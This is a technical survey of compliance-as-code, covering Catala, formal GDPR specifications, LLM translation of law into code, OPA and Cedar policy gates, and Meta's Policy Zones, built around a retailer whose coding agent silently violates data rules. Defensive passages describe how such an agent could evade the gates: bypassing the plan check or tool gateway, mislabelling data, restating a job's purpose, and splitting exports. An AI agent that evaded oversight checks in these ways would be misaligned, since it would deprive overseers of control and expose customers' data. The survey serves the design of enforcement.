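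Catala is a programming language for laws that specify how to calculate something, such as a tax or a benefit. It uses *default logic*, in which a general rule supplies a value unless an exception supplies another. A Catala program checks the exceptions first and, if exactly one applies, uses its value. If none applies, it uses the general rule, provided that the rule's condition holds. If two exceptions apply and nobody has ranked them, the program stops with an error.

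The deadline in Article 12(3) fits this pattern. For a request made on 10 February, the general rule gives 10 March, and the exception for complex requests moves the date to 10 May, as long as the retailer tells the customer about the extension in time. If an engineer later added another exception with a different date, the program would report a conflict the first time both exceptions applied.

Grimmelmann notes that exceptions are the only feature Catala adds to the lambda calculus, a minimal mathematical model of programming. Catala's designers used the language to encode the rules for French family benefits and, in the process, found a bug in the official implementation.

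A related project deals with French income tax. The French tax code runs to about 3,500 pages, and the tax authority calculates what people owe using a program written in M, a language it has used since 1990. Researchers worked out the exact meaning of M, designed a cleaner successor called M++, and wrote a compiler for both. They want the program to follow the law section by section, which should make it easier to find the code that an amendment affects.

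Separate clauses are also useful in privacy law. *Lawful and Accountable Personal Data Processing with GDPR-based Access and Usage Control* (2025) uses the eFLINT language to give each legal basis for processing, such as consent or a contract, its own clause. Every basis also requires that the purpose be specific enough. A lawyer can then revise one basis without changing the others, but someone still has to judge whether "analytics" is specific enough.

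### How a formal GDPR specification fits together

A formula is of little use unless its predicates are defined. *Towards an Enforceable GDPR Specification* (Hublet, Kvamme and Krstić, 2024) therefore divides a specification into three parts. The *ontology* lists the events and what each one means in the system. The *capabilities* state which events an enforcing program can only observe, which it can block, and which it can cause. The *policy* is the formula itself. For R3, the program might be able to cause deletions but only observe requests.

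They also set four requirements. A program must be able to enforce the policy, the system must report and control events as the specification assumes, the policy must reflect an acceptable reading of the law, and both lawyers and engineers must be able to understand it. Software can test only the first, so they propose that a lawyer and an engineer write the specification together. The two agree on the ontology before they write the policy. If the policy proves unenforceable, they try to extend the capabilities before rewording the policy.

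Hublet and colleagues tried the method on DAPRECO, an existing collection of more than 900 formulas that covers most of the GDPR. They had no lawyer for this trial. Their main example is Article 7(1), which requires a company that relies on consent to be able to demonstrate that the person consented.

They first had to infer what DAPRECO's predicates meant from how the formulas used them, because nobody had documented them. The formula linked the processing to a consent through a purpose, while the article links the two directly. They redefined the predicates to match the article.

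The formula also wrongly applied only if the person consented at the same moment the company processed the data. If a customer consented on Monday and the company used the data on Tuesday, the company would have had no duty to demonstrate anything, and a check would have passed. Hublet and colleagues corrected this by putting ONCE before the consent. They then specified that an enforcing program could block processing but only observe the other events, and used a tool called WhyEnf to confirm that blocking was enough to enforce the rule.

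Legal experts had reviewed DAPRECO's version of Article 7(1) without catching these errors. Hublet and colleagues suggest that the experts never assessed the meaning of the predicates along with the formula, and that the original notation for time was too complicated. A review of the retailer's rules should therefore include the definitions as well as the formulas.

The earlier specification in *Enforcing the GDPR* uses such formulas to cover purposes, consent, and the rights of access, rectification, erasure, restriction and objection. The articles on these subjects, together with a few others that the software supports in part, appear in 66% of the violations listed on a website that tracks GDPR fines. This is an upper bound on the share of violations the software could catch, because it may not catch every breach of an article it covers. Article 32, the source of R1, appears in 22% of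 the violations, but the specification does not cover it.

### Language models as translators

Writing these rules by hand takes lawyers and engineers a lot of time, so researchers have tried to automate the work. *Code-as-Auditor* (Kim, Kwack and colleagues, 2026) uses one language model to turn a regulation into code and another to apply the code to written descriptions of cases.

The code for each provision has three parts. An *applicable condition* tests whether the provision covers the case, a *compliance condition* tests whether the party has met it, and an *effect* records consequences for other provisions, such as an exception. A party violates a provision when the provision applies but its compliance condition fails.

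GPT-5 drafts the code and a checklist of yes-or-no questions. A verifier, also prompt-based, scores the draft from 0 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the logic reflects the article and whether the code is valid. GPT-5 then revises the draft, for up to ten rounds, and the system keeps the highest-scoring version.

Code-as-Auditor splits each question about a case into four, covering who had to act, what they had to do, when, and where, a scheme taken from the legal philosopher Hans Kelsen. In one Korean case, an agency gave 170 million facial images to 24 companies in June 2020 and published the details in October 2021. A language model working without the code classified this as compliant because the agency had disclosed the information. Code-as-Auditor checked the date separately and found a violation, since the law requires people to be able to see the information at any time.

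Kim and colleagues compared the system with direct prompting and with four other ways of representing the law. One describes each flow of information by five attributes, another records who must or may do what, and two use forms of logic. GPT-5 produced all the representations, and a much smaller model, Qwen2.5-7B, judged the cases. The table gives F1 scores out of 100, which combine the share of real violations a method finds with the share of its reported violations that are real.

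| Method | EU AI Act | GDPR | Korean privacy law |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct prompting | 46.0 | 43.5 | 29.4 |
| Best of the four other methods | 87.6 | 57.8 | 43.0 |
| Code-as-Auditor | 90.7 | 61.2 | 55.3 |

The advantage is largest for the Korean law, which has the most cross-references and conditions for its length. Even there, the system found only 80% of the violations, and its F1 score implies that more than half of the violations it reported were false. A company could use the system to suggest provisions for a lawyer to review, but a gate with that error rate would block many lawful changes and still let some unlawful ones through.

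The Korean results come from short GPT-5 summaries of 406 decisions by the country's privacy regulator. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that these summaries may leave out misleading or buried details, so raw case files could be harder. On two other tests, about US telemarketing and tax rules, Code-as-Auditor beat the best general-purpose model by only 1.3 and 1.4 points.

Without the verification loop, the generated code was invalid and every score fell to zero. But with 14 rounds, the F1 score was 12.7 points lower for the GDPR and 16.3 points lower for the Korean law, which the researchers attribute to overly rigid reasoning. They also state that the loop checks whether the code is a well-formed decision procedure, but does not establish that it preserves the meaning of the law. For example, a computer could easily evaluate the DAPRECO formula with the mistimed consent, even though the formula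 did not preserve the law's meaning.

In Code-as-Auditor, an answer can be true, false or unknown, and the system does not report a violation that depends on an unknown fact. That makes sense for a regulator that has to prove a breach, but it would be risky at the retailer. A gate that worked the same way would approve the analytics store whenever its encryption setting was missing from the records, so the retailer's gate should block a change until someone supplies the missing fact.

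## Policy-as-code: checking configurations and actions before they take effect

*Policy-as-code* is a common way to build a gate that an agent cannot get past by arguing. The company writes its checkable rules in a machine-readable language, and a separate program, the *policy engine*, checks each change or action against them before it takes effect. The rules are stored separately from the code they govern, so an agent can rewrite the whole export job without changing the rule on encryption.

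Each check has four parts. The *input* is a structured description of a proposed change or action, such as the settings of a new data store, or the tool an agent is about to call and the values it will pass. The *policy* states the conditions, the *engine* applies them to the input, and the *decision* to allow or deny goes back to the program that requested the check. That program has to enforce the decision, because a pipeline that ignores a denial will still deploy the change.

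A policy engine can evaluate only what its input describes. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a typical data-access policy that checks the user's login and role, the device and the sensitivity of the data, but has no field for the action. With that policy, an engine could not distinguish an analyst who looks up one customer from an agent that copies the whole table.

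### R1 in Open Policy Agent

Open Policy Agent (OPA) is an open-source engine with its own policy language, Rego. It reads its input as JSON, a common text format for structured data.

Suppose the retailer manages its cloud systems with Terraform, a tool that creates them from configuration files. An author writes down the desired settings, and Terraform works out which changes would produce them. It can save these changes as a *plan* before it makes any of them. The coding agent's file describes the analytics store as a database in Amazon's cloud and includes this line:

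```
storage_encrypted = var.production
```

The variable `production` is false unless someone sets it, and the agent has not. Terraform replaces the variable with its value, so the plan, shortened here, contains the result:

```
{ "resource_changes": [ {
    "address": "aws_db_instance.analytics",
    "type": "aws_db_instance",
    "change": { "actions": ["create"],
                "after": { "storage_encrypted": false } } } ] }
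```

The retailer's policy for R1 could look like this:

```
package r1

default allow := false

allow if {
  input.resource_changes
  count(deny) == 0
}

deny contains msg if {
  some r in input.resource_changes
  r.type == "aws_db_instance"
  r.change.after != null
  not r.change.after.storage_encrypted == true
  msg := sprintf("R1: %s is not encrypted", [r.address])
}
```

The last block collects reasons to refuse the plan. It adds a message for every resource `r` that is a database, will still exist after the change, and does not have encryption set to true. The plan passes only if it contains a list of changes and the policy has found no reason to refuse it. For the analytics store, OPA returns:

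```
{ "allow": false,
  "deny": ["R1: aws_db_instance.analytics is not encrypted"] }
```

The pipeline stops and shows the message to the agent, which changes its line to `storage_encrypted = true`. The new plan produces an empty list of denials, so OPA allows it. The pipeline should then deploy that saved plan, because a regenerated plan could include changes that OPA has not checked. Amazon lets customers encrypt a database of this type only when they create it, so if the retailer found the fault a month later, it would have to move the data to a new database.

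Small details of the policy determine what it catches. Without the line `input.resource_changes`, an empty file would pass because it contains no unencrypted databases. The policy needs `== true` because a setting that the author left out can appear in the plan as `null`, which Rego does not count as false. The shorter condition `not r.change.after.storage_encrypted` would miss such a database. The policy covers every database, which is stricter than R1 but prevents an agent from avoiding the check by failing to mark a store as holding customer data.

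### Why the plan is safer than the source text

A scanner that searched the agent's file for `storage_encrypted = false` would find nothing. The pattern-matching scorer in the SOC 2 study failed similarly when a condition elsewhere in the file determined a setting. Values can also come from defaults or from shared modules in other files. Terraform has to resolve all of these to make a plan, so checking the plan tests the value that will take effect.

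Some values remain unknown even then, such as the identifier of an encryption key that Terraform will create in the same run. As with a missing record, the retailer's gate should deny a plan if the policy depends on an unknown value, but this can block correct work. Jouini (2026) had to correct false denials of this kind in an existing set of test tasks before using it in *Verifier-First Evaluation of Agentic LLMs for Infrastructure-as-Code Generation*.

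Jouini had language models write Terraform configurations for 186 tasks and put each one through three stages: Terraform's check of the file, Terraform's plan, and an OPA policy. Without feedback or documentation, GPT-5.4 failed the first stage on 28 tasks and the second on 14. OPA then rejected 28 of the 144 configurations that had passed both Terraform stages and were ready to deploy. The policies tested whether a configuration did what the task asked, not whether it was lawful, but the result shows that a configuration can pass Terraform's checks and still violate a policy.

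Jouini also found that GPT-4o failed the OPA stage on fewer tasks when it could read the policy. With access to documentation and up to three retries after error messages, it failed on 14 tasks. When the policy text was added to its prompt, it failed on three. The retailer should probably let its agent read the R1 policy, as long as the agent cannot edit it.

Ready-made policies save work, but they define "secure" differently. Vargas, Mansilha and Kreutz (2026), in *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform*, ran two popular scanners, Checkov and Trivy, on configurations that seven models wrote for 17 scenarios. The configurations Claude Opus 4 wrote under a detailed security prompt had a pass rate of 92.5% with Trivy and 23.1% with Checkov. A pass therefore means little until someone has compared the scanner's rules with the company's own.

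### Cedar: permit, forbid and denial by default

Rego can express almost any condition, but it has no built-in idea of permission. The words `allow` and `deny` in the R1 policy mean something only because the policy defines them and the pipeline reads them. Cedar, a language from Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud division, is narrower. Its policies decide whether a *principal* (a user or program) may perform an *action* on a *resource*. A simple version of R4, for changes with one author and at most one approver, takes two rules:

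```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { resource has approver };

forbid (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { resource has approver &&
       resource.approver == resource.author };
```

Cedar allows a request only if at least one `permit` rule matches it and no `forbid` rule does. If nobody has approved the change, no rule matches and Cedar denies the deployment by default. If the author approved it, both the `permit` and `forbid` rules match, and Cedar denies the deployment because `forbid` overrides `permit`. The order of the rules makes no difference. Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024, *Cedar*) proved these properties in Lean, a language for computer-checked proofs. To check that the engine companies run matches the Lean model, they gave both the same random inputs and compared the answers. This testing uncovered nearly two dozen bugs.

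When a rule causes an error, Cedar ignores that rule and decides using the others, as *How We Built Cedar* (2024) explains. Ignoring a `permit` can only reduce access, but ignoring a `forbid` can let through a change that the rule was meant to block. The second rule above would cause an error for every unapproved change if it read `resource.approver` without first checking that an approver exists. Cedar's validator catches this mistake by comparing the rules with a *schema*, a list of the types of things in the system and their attributes. Validation is optional, so the retailer's pipeline should reject any policy that has not passed it.

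Cutler and colleagues also compared speed on three example applications, and Cedar's median decision was 43 to 81 times faster than Rego's. In a file-sharing application, Cedar took 4 to 5 microseconds, while Rego's time rose from 76 to 676 microseconds as the number of users, groups, folders and documents grew from 5 to 50 each. Most of the researchers worked at AWS, and the examples rely on nested groups, which Cedar supports directly and Rego has to compute. The difference could matter to a service that checks every request, but nobody would notice it in a pipeline that checks one plan per deployment.

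### Proving that an edit grants no new access

Cedar's more important advantage for silent violations is that a program can compare two versions of a policy over every possible request. Suppose an agent adds a rule for emergencies:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
when { resource.urgent };
```

Let *a* mean that the change has an approver, *s* that the approver is also the author, and *u* that the change is urgent. The old and new policies allow a deployment under these conditions:

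```
old = a AND NOT (a AND s)
new = (a OR u) AND NOT (a AND s)
```

A program called an *SMT solver* checks whether the edit grants new access by looking for values that make `new AND NOT old` true. It finds one solution, in which *a* is false and *u* is true, which represents an urgent change that nobody has approved. The `forbid` rule does not stop this change because it applies only when there is an approver. The edited policy would thus accept an urgent change with no approval, even though it would reject one approved by its own author.

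A stronger prohibition closes the gap:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"deploy", resource)
unless { resource has approver &&
         resource.approver != resource.author };
```

If this rule replaces the first `forbid`, both versions reduce to `a AND NOT s`, so no values can make `new AND NOT old` true. The solver can establish this, which proves that the emergency rule grants no access the old policy denied.

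A person could check the eight combinations in this example by hand. Real policies involve any number of users, names and amounts, and a solver can check them only if it can translate the policy language completely. Cedar leaves out general loops for this reason. Rego belongs to the Datalog family of languages, and Cutler and colleagues point out that no algorithm can decide in every case whether two Datalog programs are equivalent.

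*SymCert* (Torlak, 2026) proves in Lean that the translation neither misses a difference between two policies nor reports one that does not exist, assuming the solver works correctly. On published example applications, the solver typically took less than 40 milliseconds per question, so a pipeline could compare the policies on every edit.

AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* describes an open-source tool that compares an old policy with a new one and reports, for each action, whether the new policy is equivalent, more permissive, less permissive, or incomparable (each allows something the other denies). In one example, a developer splits a long rule for a photo-sharing application into three shorter ones that together look equivalent to it. The tool reports that the new version is less permissive, because a `forbid` rule meant for strangers also stops owners from opening their own private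 photos.

The retailer could let equivalent edits through automatically and send more permissive and incomparable ones to a person. It should not assume that less permissive edits are safe, because the deletion program needs permission to delete records from every store, and an edit that removed this permission would break R3. The comparison also uses the old policy as its standard, so if that policy allowed too much, an equivalent one does too.

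### Checking an agent's tool calls

An agent can do harm without deploying anything, for instance by using a tool that exports data. AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore* describes a service that applies Cedar to such actions. The agent sends its tool calls through a gateway, which checks each one against the company's policies and logs the decision. Once a company attaches policies, the gateway blocks any call they do not permit. According to AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows*, the gateway also gives the agent a list of tools that omits any the policies would always refuse.

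The retailer could use such a gateway for R5. A simplified rule for an export tool might permit only three columns:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"create_export", resource)
when { ["country", "order_date", "order_total"]
         .containsAll(context.input.columns) };
```

The policy rejects a request that includes birth dates but accepts one with an empty list of columns, because an empty list contains nothing outside the three allowed columns. If the export tool treated an empty list as "all columns", the agent could copy the whole table without violating the policy, so whoever writes the rule needs to know how the tool behaves.

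Administrators can also describe a rule in plain English and have a language model draft it in Cedar. The service first validates the draft against a schema it generates from the tool descriptions. It then uses a solver to look for rules that allow everything, deny everything, or contain conditions that can never hold, such as requiring a customer to be in both the gold and platinum tiers. These checks find drafts that make no sense, but they cannot find a sensible rule that differs from what the administrator meant, such as a refund limit of $5,000 instead of $500.

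AWS states that this drafting process significantly improves accuracy, but gives no figures. It also calls the gateway a checkpoint that the model can't circumvent, but notes that enforcement applies to tool traffic routed through the gateway. An agent that can run its own scripts and has a database password could export the table without making a tool call.

### How well language models write policies

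Using language models to draft policies is attractive because few lawyers or managers know Rego or Cedar. Zhou, Vatsa and Eiers (2026), in *RAISE*, tested GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5 on 375 invented scenarios, with one attempt each and no feedback. The models wrote valid Cedar in 98% and 100% of cases, but only 34% and 31% of the policies met every requirement.

In one scenario, a company lets its finance managers pay invoices only during business hours. Each invoice also needs approval, unless the request comes from the company network. A typical mistake is to write the network exception as a separate `permit` rule, which lets managers on the network pay at night too. The emergency rule for deployments went wrong in the same way. A generated set of checks defined the correct answer in this study, so some of the failures may reflect a different reading of an ambiguous requirement.

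Gupta and Sreenivasamurthy (2026), in *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies*, had Claude translate 372 requirements into Rego. A single prompt produced a policy that compiled and passed all tests for 15.3% of the requirements. A longer process reached 50.3% by first splitting each requirement into parts such as the person, the action and the condition, and later having the model fix any errors. Most of the gap came from the single prompt producing code for only 77 requirements. On those 77, the single prompt succeeded for 74.0% and the longer process for 90.9%.

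Eight of the 77 requirements prohibited something, and the single prompt produced a working `deny` rule for only three of them. In the other cases, the code often set `allow` to false by default. Such code compiles, but it blocks the action only until someone adds another rule that permits it. The longer process got seven of the eight right, but it derived its tests from its own reading of each requirement, so code based on a misreading could still pass.

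Precise feedback helps here, as it does with instruction files. Zhou and colleagues trained a small model that got 43% of the policies right. When they showed it which checks it had failed, with an example of a request its policy decided wrongly, it reached 64%. Telling it only that it had failed added two points.

*AutoCedar* (Vatsa, Shome and colleagues, 2026) places the human decision earlier. It breaks a document into single conditions, which a person or another model approves one at a time. It then uses these conditions to calculate a *floor* (the access the policy must grant) and a *ceiling* (the most it may grant). A model writes the policy, and a solver checks it against both. A floor that included the deletion program's permissions would catch the R3 problem described above.

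On 200 test cases, this process produced a policy exactly equivalent to the reference in 178, compared with 132 when the same model wrote the policy directly. All 197 policies it returned had passed the solver's checks against their approved targets, but 19 of them were not equivalent to the reference. The retailer can use a solver to compare the policy with the target, but someone has to read the target closely.

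### Machine-readable compliance catalogues

A company with hundreds of controls must also track which policy covers which control. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes a format for this purpose, the Open Security Controls Assessment Language (OSCAL). An OSCAL *catalogue* gives every control an identifier, and a *profile* selects the controls that apply to a particular system. Other documents record how the system implements each control and what an assessment found.

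In NIST's main catalogue, for example, SC-28 covers the protection of stored information, and SC-28(1) adds encryption. The retailer could attach that identifier to its R1 policy and have the pipeline file each OPA decision as evidence for the control. OSCAL does not make the control checkable, because the requirement in the catalogue entry is still written in English and someone has to translate it into Rego.

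FedRAMP, the programme that authorises cloud services for US federal agencies, is trying to base approval on such evidence. Its traditional process relies heavily on long written descriptions of controls. In March 2025 FedRAMP launched a new process, FedRAMP 20x, which it piloted first with low-risk services. The new process sets out *key security indicators*, short statements of what a secure service achieves, and FedRAMP expects providers to automate much of the proof. The scheme does not apply to the retailer, but the idea would suit it because a daily check can find a setting that someone changed after the last audit.

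### Where the method breaks

The engine checks only the input it receives. If the agent creates the analytics store with a direct command to the cloud provider, there is no Terraform plan and OPA never runs. The retailer can prevent this by giving only the pipeline permission to create stores. Even within a plan, the R1 policy covers only one type of database, so an unencrypted data warehouse would pass. A safer version would deny every resource type that nobody has reviewed, but it would also block some harmless changes until someone reviewed the types involved.

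False facts are harder to exclude. Suppose the retailer relaxes the R1 policy for stores with the label "no customer data". An agent that wrongly puts this label on the nightly copy gets its plan approved, and the log shows a correct decision. AWS distinguishes between facts from a signed login token, which the model cannot alter, and values the model supplies in its tool call. For R4, the approver's name should come from the review system, never from a field the agent fills in.

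Rules that depend on history are also hard to enforce this way. Cedar stores nothing between requests, which helps make it fast and easy to analyse. If the retailer limits exports to 1,000 customers a day, an agent can export 900 in the morning and 900 in the afternoon, because each request is under the limit. The export tool could count the customers and include the total in the input, but then the total also has to be correct. R3 is harder still, because no request triggers a check when the 30 days run out. The retailer needs a monitor that watches the running system.

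Finally, a policy can be correct and still enforce the wrong control. Encrypted storage protects the data from someone who obtains the disks, but anyone with a database login can read it as plain text. If the retailer gave all 600 employees a login, OPA would still report that R1 holds, although the data's security would hardly satisfy Article 32. Vatsa and colleagues describe a similar error in a music application where band members may download their band's album. If the schema records only that a user has the role "band member", members of any band can download it, and no later check can reveal the mistake because every check uses the same schema.

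R2 has no suitable setting to check. A Terraform plan gives the size, location and encryption of the analytics store, but not the purpose for which customers gave their data or the purpose for which the analysts want it. To check R2, that information must be attached to the data.

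## Tracking which purposes data may be used for

Companies usually protect stored data with an *access list*, which names the people and programs that may read a particular store. Access lists cannot enforce R2, because they control who can open a store but not where the data goes afterwards. The retailer's agent is on the list for the customer table, so it may read every row. It then writes the rows to the analytics store, where everyone on that store's list can read them for any purpose. None of this violates either list.

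To get around this, a company can keep the data for each purpose in a separate store, or add a check to the code wherever it processes the data. Meta used both methods and found that they needed constant audits, since any change to the code could make a check obsolete. Meta also mapped which datasets fed which others, known as *data lineage*, but the map could reveal a forbidden transfer only after it had happened. When privacy requirements began to span dozens of its systems, Meta turned to *information flow control*, which means labelling data with restrictions and checking that they are followed everywhere the data flows.

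### How labels restrict data

Labels have an order. *Flexible Dynamic Information Flow Control in the Presence of Exceptions* (2012) gives the usual notation, in which L1 ⊑ L2 means that data with label L1 can flow to a place with label L2. The flow is safe only if L2 is at least as restrictive as L1. If each label stands for a set of allowed purposes, a label with fewer purposes is more restrictive:

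```
L1 ⊑ L2   if   purposes(L2) ⊆ purposes(L1)
```

The symbol ⊆ means that every purpose on the left also appears on the right. When a job combines two sources, its output may keep only the purposes that both sources allow:

```
purposes(output) ⊆ purposes(source1) ∩ purposes(source2)
```

Suppose the customer table allows delivery and support, and the payments table allows delivery and fraud checks. A table that combines them may be used only for delivery, because that is the only purpose both sources allow. The same limit applies to anything derived from the combined table, including copies of copies.

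### Checking the customer export against R2

Suppose the retailer gives the customer table the label CUSTOMER_DATA, and a central file lists delivery and support as the label's only purposes. The agent's nightly job runs this query:

```
INSERT INTO analytics.customers
SELECT * FROM shop.customers
```

The flow check needs the source's label, the destination's label and the purpose of the job. The agent might make several attempts to get the job through:

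| Attempt | Label on the analytics store | Purpose of the job | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The job as first written | None | Analytics | Refused, because the destination lacks the source's label |
| The agent labels the store | CUSTOMER_DATA | Analytics | Refused, because the label does not allow analytics |
| The agent restates the purpose | CUSTOMER_DATA | Support | Allowed, but the copy may serve only delivery and support |
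| The retailer declares analytics as a purpose | CUSTOMER_DATA | Analytics | Allowed |

The first attempt fails because data in an unlabelled store could go anywhere. Labelling the store solves that problem but also applies the label's restrictions to it. In the third attempt the copy succeeds, but the analysts still can't use the data because the check rejects their queries, whose purpose is analytics.

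If the analysts also gave "support" as their purpose, every check would pass and the retailer would break R2 without noticing. The purpose should therefore come from a record that neither the agent nor the analysts can edit, such as the register of approved projects.

The label gives the category of data that the formula for R2 needs, which a program could not determine from the analytics store alone. The central file lists the declared purposes. Someone still has to decide whether to add analytics to that list, and whether the law would regard analytics as compatible with the original purpose.

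### Policy Zones, step by step

Meta calls its information flow control system Policy Zones. Meta explains it using data about Messenger messages, such as delivery times, excluding their content. This data ends up in a *data warehouse*, a central store for analysis and AI training.

1. An engineer attaches the annotation MESSAGING_DATA to the logger, the code that records message events. The logger's data may then flow only to places with the same annotation, and a central configuration lists the allowed purposes. The first such place is the queue that carries events to the warehouse.
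2. Another engineer writes an SQL query that reads the table `message_metadata`, counts the messages each user sent that day and writes the totals to `messages_sent`. A parser intercepts the query and extracts its inputs, its outputs and what it does to the data.
3. The Policy Evaluation Service collects the purpose limits of all the source tables and compares each one with the purpose of the query. It can also check that the destination has the sources' annotations, or that the job has checked each user's consent.
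4. If the flow passes, the service issues a cryptographically signed token that records the context of the decision. The token accompanies the query through the engines that run it.
5. The Warehouse Permission Service receives the token with each request to read or write a table, and makes the final decision.

The permission service existed before Policy Zones and enforced the access lists. It checked each request separately, such as a user's request to read a particular table, and had no information about where the data would go next. The token identifies the read as part of a flow that has passed the check for MESSAGING_DATA. Because the token is signed, a job should not be able to forge an approval.

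Policy Zones also covers AI training. Each training job has a "model type", such as a spam filter for messages, which represents a business purpose and has its own annotation. The system applies that annotation to whatever the job writes, including temporary tables, so a model trained on restricted data is also restricted.

Meta reports that Policy Zones controls access to millions of datasets and analyses tens of millions of data flows a day, from hundreds of thousands of different queries. It also reports trillions of consent checks per hour. Meta's figures show that flow checks can run in a very large warehouse, but they don't measure how many forbidden uses the checks stop or miss.

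### Adding a restriction to a running system

A new label can stop lawful work. If the retailer labelled the customer table and enforced the label the same day, it might block the job that sends addresses to the courier, only because nobody had labelled the courier's table yet.

Meta therefore simulates a new annotation before enforcing it. An engineer proposes the annotation for a dataset, and a tool set called Policy Zone Manager follows the lineage map to find the flows that enforcement would break. The tools suspend these flows and track each suspension until an engineer resolves it. "Suspend" presumably means temporarily exempting a flow from enforcement, not stopping it, since the aim is to avoid disrupting production.

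Meta describes three ways an engineer can resolve a flow. If the use is allowed, they label the destination, as the retailer would do with the courier's table. If the use is forbidden, they block the flow. If the restricted data never reaches the destination, they mark the flow as *reclassified*, which permits it without a label. This might apply to a job that reads the customer table only to confirm that last night's update arrived.

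Until then the system runs in logging mode, which records violations without blocking them. Once enforcement starts, Policy Zones denies any flow with an unresolved violation, including flows that later code changes create. That last property matters most for automated changes, because the same check will apply when a coding agent adds a new export next year. Preparation can be slow, and for some requirements Meta needed hundreds or even thousands of engineers to complete the implementation and audits.

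The logging phase also creates a legal risk. Listing a forbidden use makes it visible, but the use is still a breach for as long as it continues, and the retailer now has a written record of it. The retailer would need a deadline for each exemption and someone responsible for meeting it.

### Labels that spread too far

Derived data is always at least as restricted as its sources, so labels accumulate, which researchers call *label creep*. For example, a weekly total of orders per country inherits CUSTOMER_DATA from the customer table, although it may reveal nothing about any person. If enough harmless datasets become restricted, people will look for ways around the labels.

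AI agents make the problem worse because nobody can yet trace which parts of a language model's input influenced its output. According to *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), the only safe assumption at present is that the output carries the labels of everything the model read. *Flowsh* (2026) applies a similar assumption to the commands an agent runs. It gives each file a single label and combines the labels of all a command's inputs, so an output can inherit a restriction from a file that did not affect it.

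In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) used simulations to test whether changing how agents are arranged would limit the spread of sensitivity labels. Each simulation divided a task of 20 tool calls among five agents. An agent was labeled sensitive once it received sensitive data and kept that label afterward. The researchers measured the share of calls that were sensitive. With four sensitive tools, passing all data through a central coordinator raised this share by about five percentage points compared with an ideal layout in which agents exchanged data directly. Assigning the sensitive tools to particular agents reduced the share. But labels spread even in the ideal layout, and the researchers conclude that a system needs some way to remove them. The simulation used no language models, so the percentages are only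 a rough guide to real systems.

Finer labels reduce the spread of restrictions. Policy Zones can label a table, a column or a row, so a query that reads only unrestricted columns need not inherit any restrictions. However, finer labeling means more labels to maintain, and in the talk *Policy Zones*, Meta engineer Waye (2025) lists the choice of granularity among the main design challenges.

### Deciding when a label may come off

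Reclassification is the controlled way to stop a label from spreading. Meta sets separate rules for each annotation. Depending on the annotation, Meta may allow reclassification based on a mathematical technique that hides individuals in the results, a safeguard in another privacy system, or a review by a human expert.

An expert reviewing the retailer's weekly totals would have to consider whether small groups could identify customers. A total of 40,000 orders from France identifies nobody, but a row with one order from Malta might. The expert could allow reclassification only for groups of at least 50 customers, and a program could then enforce that minimum, although no program could establish that 50 is enough.

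Meta originally tried to avoid reclassification decisions by writing more detailed policies, in a language that could express most of the subtleties. Engineers did not need to reclassify anything, but they struggled to understand why the system had blocked a data flow. Meta then replaced that language with flat, readable labels and handled the subtleties through reclassification. This made the checks easier to use, but moved much of the legal judgement outside them.

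*Purpose Limitation with Policy Zones* (Marsala, 2025) lists three other designs that Meta adopted and later had to rework. One passed policies automatically from service to service, another used one policy to cover all purpose requirements, and a third ran all the checks at one chokepoint in front of the data stores. Meta has explained that with a single annotation scheme, combining data under several requirements caused conflicts that were hard to resolve, so each requirement now has its own annotations. The chokepoint may have had the same limitation as the old permission service, which checked individual requests without information about the flow they belonged to.

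### Code that is harder to follow than SQL

An SQL query names the tables it reads and writes, which makes it easy to parse. A general-purpose program can read a table into memory, transform it in any number of steps and write the result somewhere else an hour later. Meta calls such steps *opaque operators*. It handles some by logging what a job reads and linking this to what the job later writes, and for others it has gone back to keeping the data in separate stores. If the retailer's agent wrote its export as a Python script instead of a query, a check that parsed only SQL would miss it.

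Static analysis, which examines source code without running it, can follow data through ordinary programs. *Paralegal* (Adam, Zech and colleagues, 2025) presents a static analysis tool for the programming language Rust. A privacy engineer writes a policy using terms such as "user data" and "deletes", and the developers attach these terms to the code as *markers*. The tool builds a graph of how each value in the program depends on others, then searches it for paths that the policy forbids or requires.

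In the blogging program Plume, for example, the policy required every type of user data to reach a deletion query that the program executes. Paralegal found no such path for comments, which stayed in the database when a user deleted their account. Across eight applications, the tool found seven bugs, two of them previously unknown. It took less than 2.2 seconds on most and 22.5 seconds on the slowest, so a pipeline could run it on every merge.

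The markers also survived frequent code changes. Adam and colleagues ran one policy on more than 900 working versions of a database program, covering almost three years of development. The policy never needed an edit, and only two changes affected the markers. One needed no action, and the other made the check fail, which would have alerted the developers.

Paralegal can enforce some rules that labels cannot. Adam and colleagues wrote 11 policies for the eight applications, and classic information flow control could express only six of them. Such control can forbid a flow but cannot require one, so it cannot enforce deletion. The retailer's labels could still help with R3, because every store labelled CUSTOMER_DATA belongs on the deletion program's list.

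For R2, Paralegal is less useful. Only one of the 11 policies concerned purpose limitation, and none of the seven bugs did. Paralegal also cannot track data after it leaves the program through a file or database. It could follow customer data inside an export job written in Rust, but it could not connect the analysts' later queries to the customer table. Policy Zones can make that connection because the label stays with the stored data. Paralegal's advantage is that it can find a fault before anyone deploys the code, so a company could reasonably use both.

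### Missing labels and AI that supplies them

All these checks depend on the first label. If nobody labels the customer table, the check treats the export as a flow between two unrestricted stores and allows it. A company with millions of data fields cannot label them all by hand, and a field's name is a poor guide to what it holds. Meta's *Privacy Aware Infrastructure in the AI Native Era* (2026) gives the example of a field called "age", which may hold a person's age or the number of seconds a system should keep a temporary file.

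Meta uses a language model to propose classifications for new or ambiguous fields. The model receives evidence about where a field comes from and how the code uses it. In the "age" example, this evidence corrected an error that rewording the prompt had not reliably fixed. When a pattern proves stable, the system turns it into a fixed rule, and a person must approve any rule that could change how Meta protects sensitive data. Fixed rules now handle about 85% of classifications and the model handles the rest.

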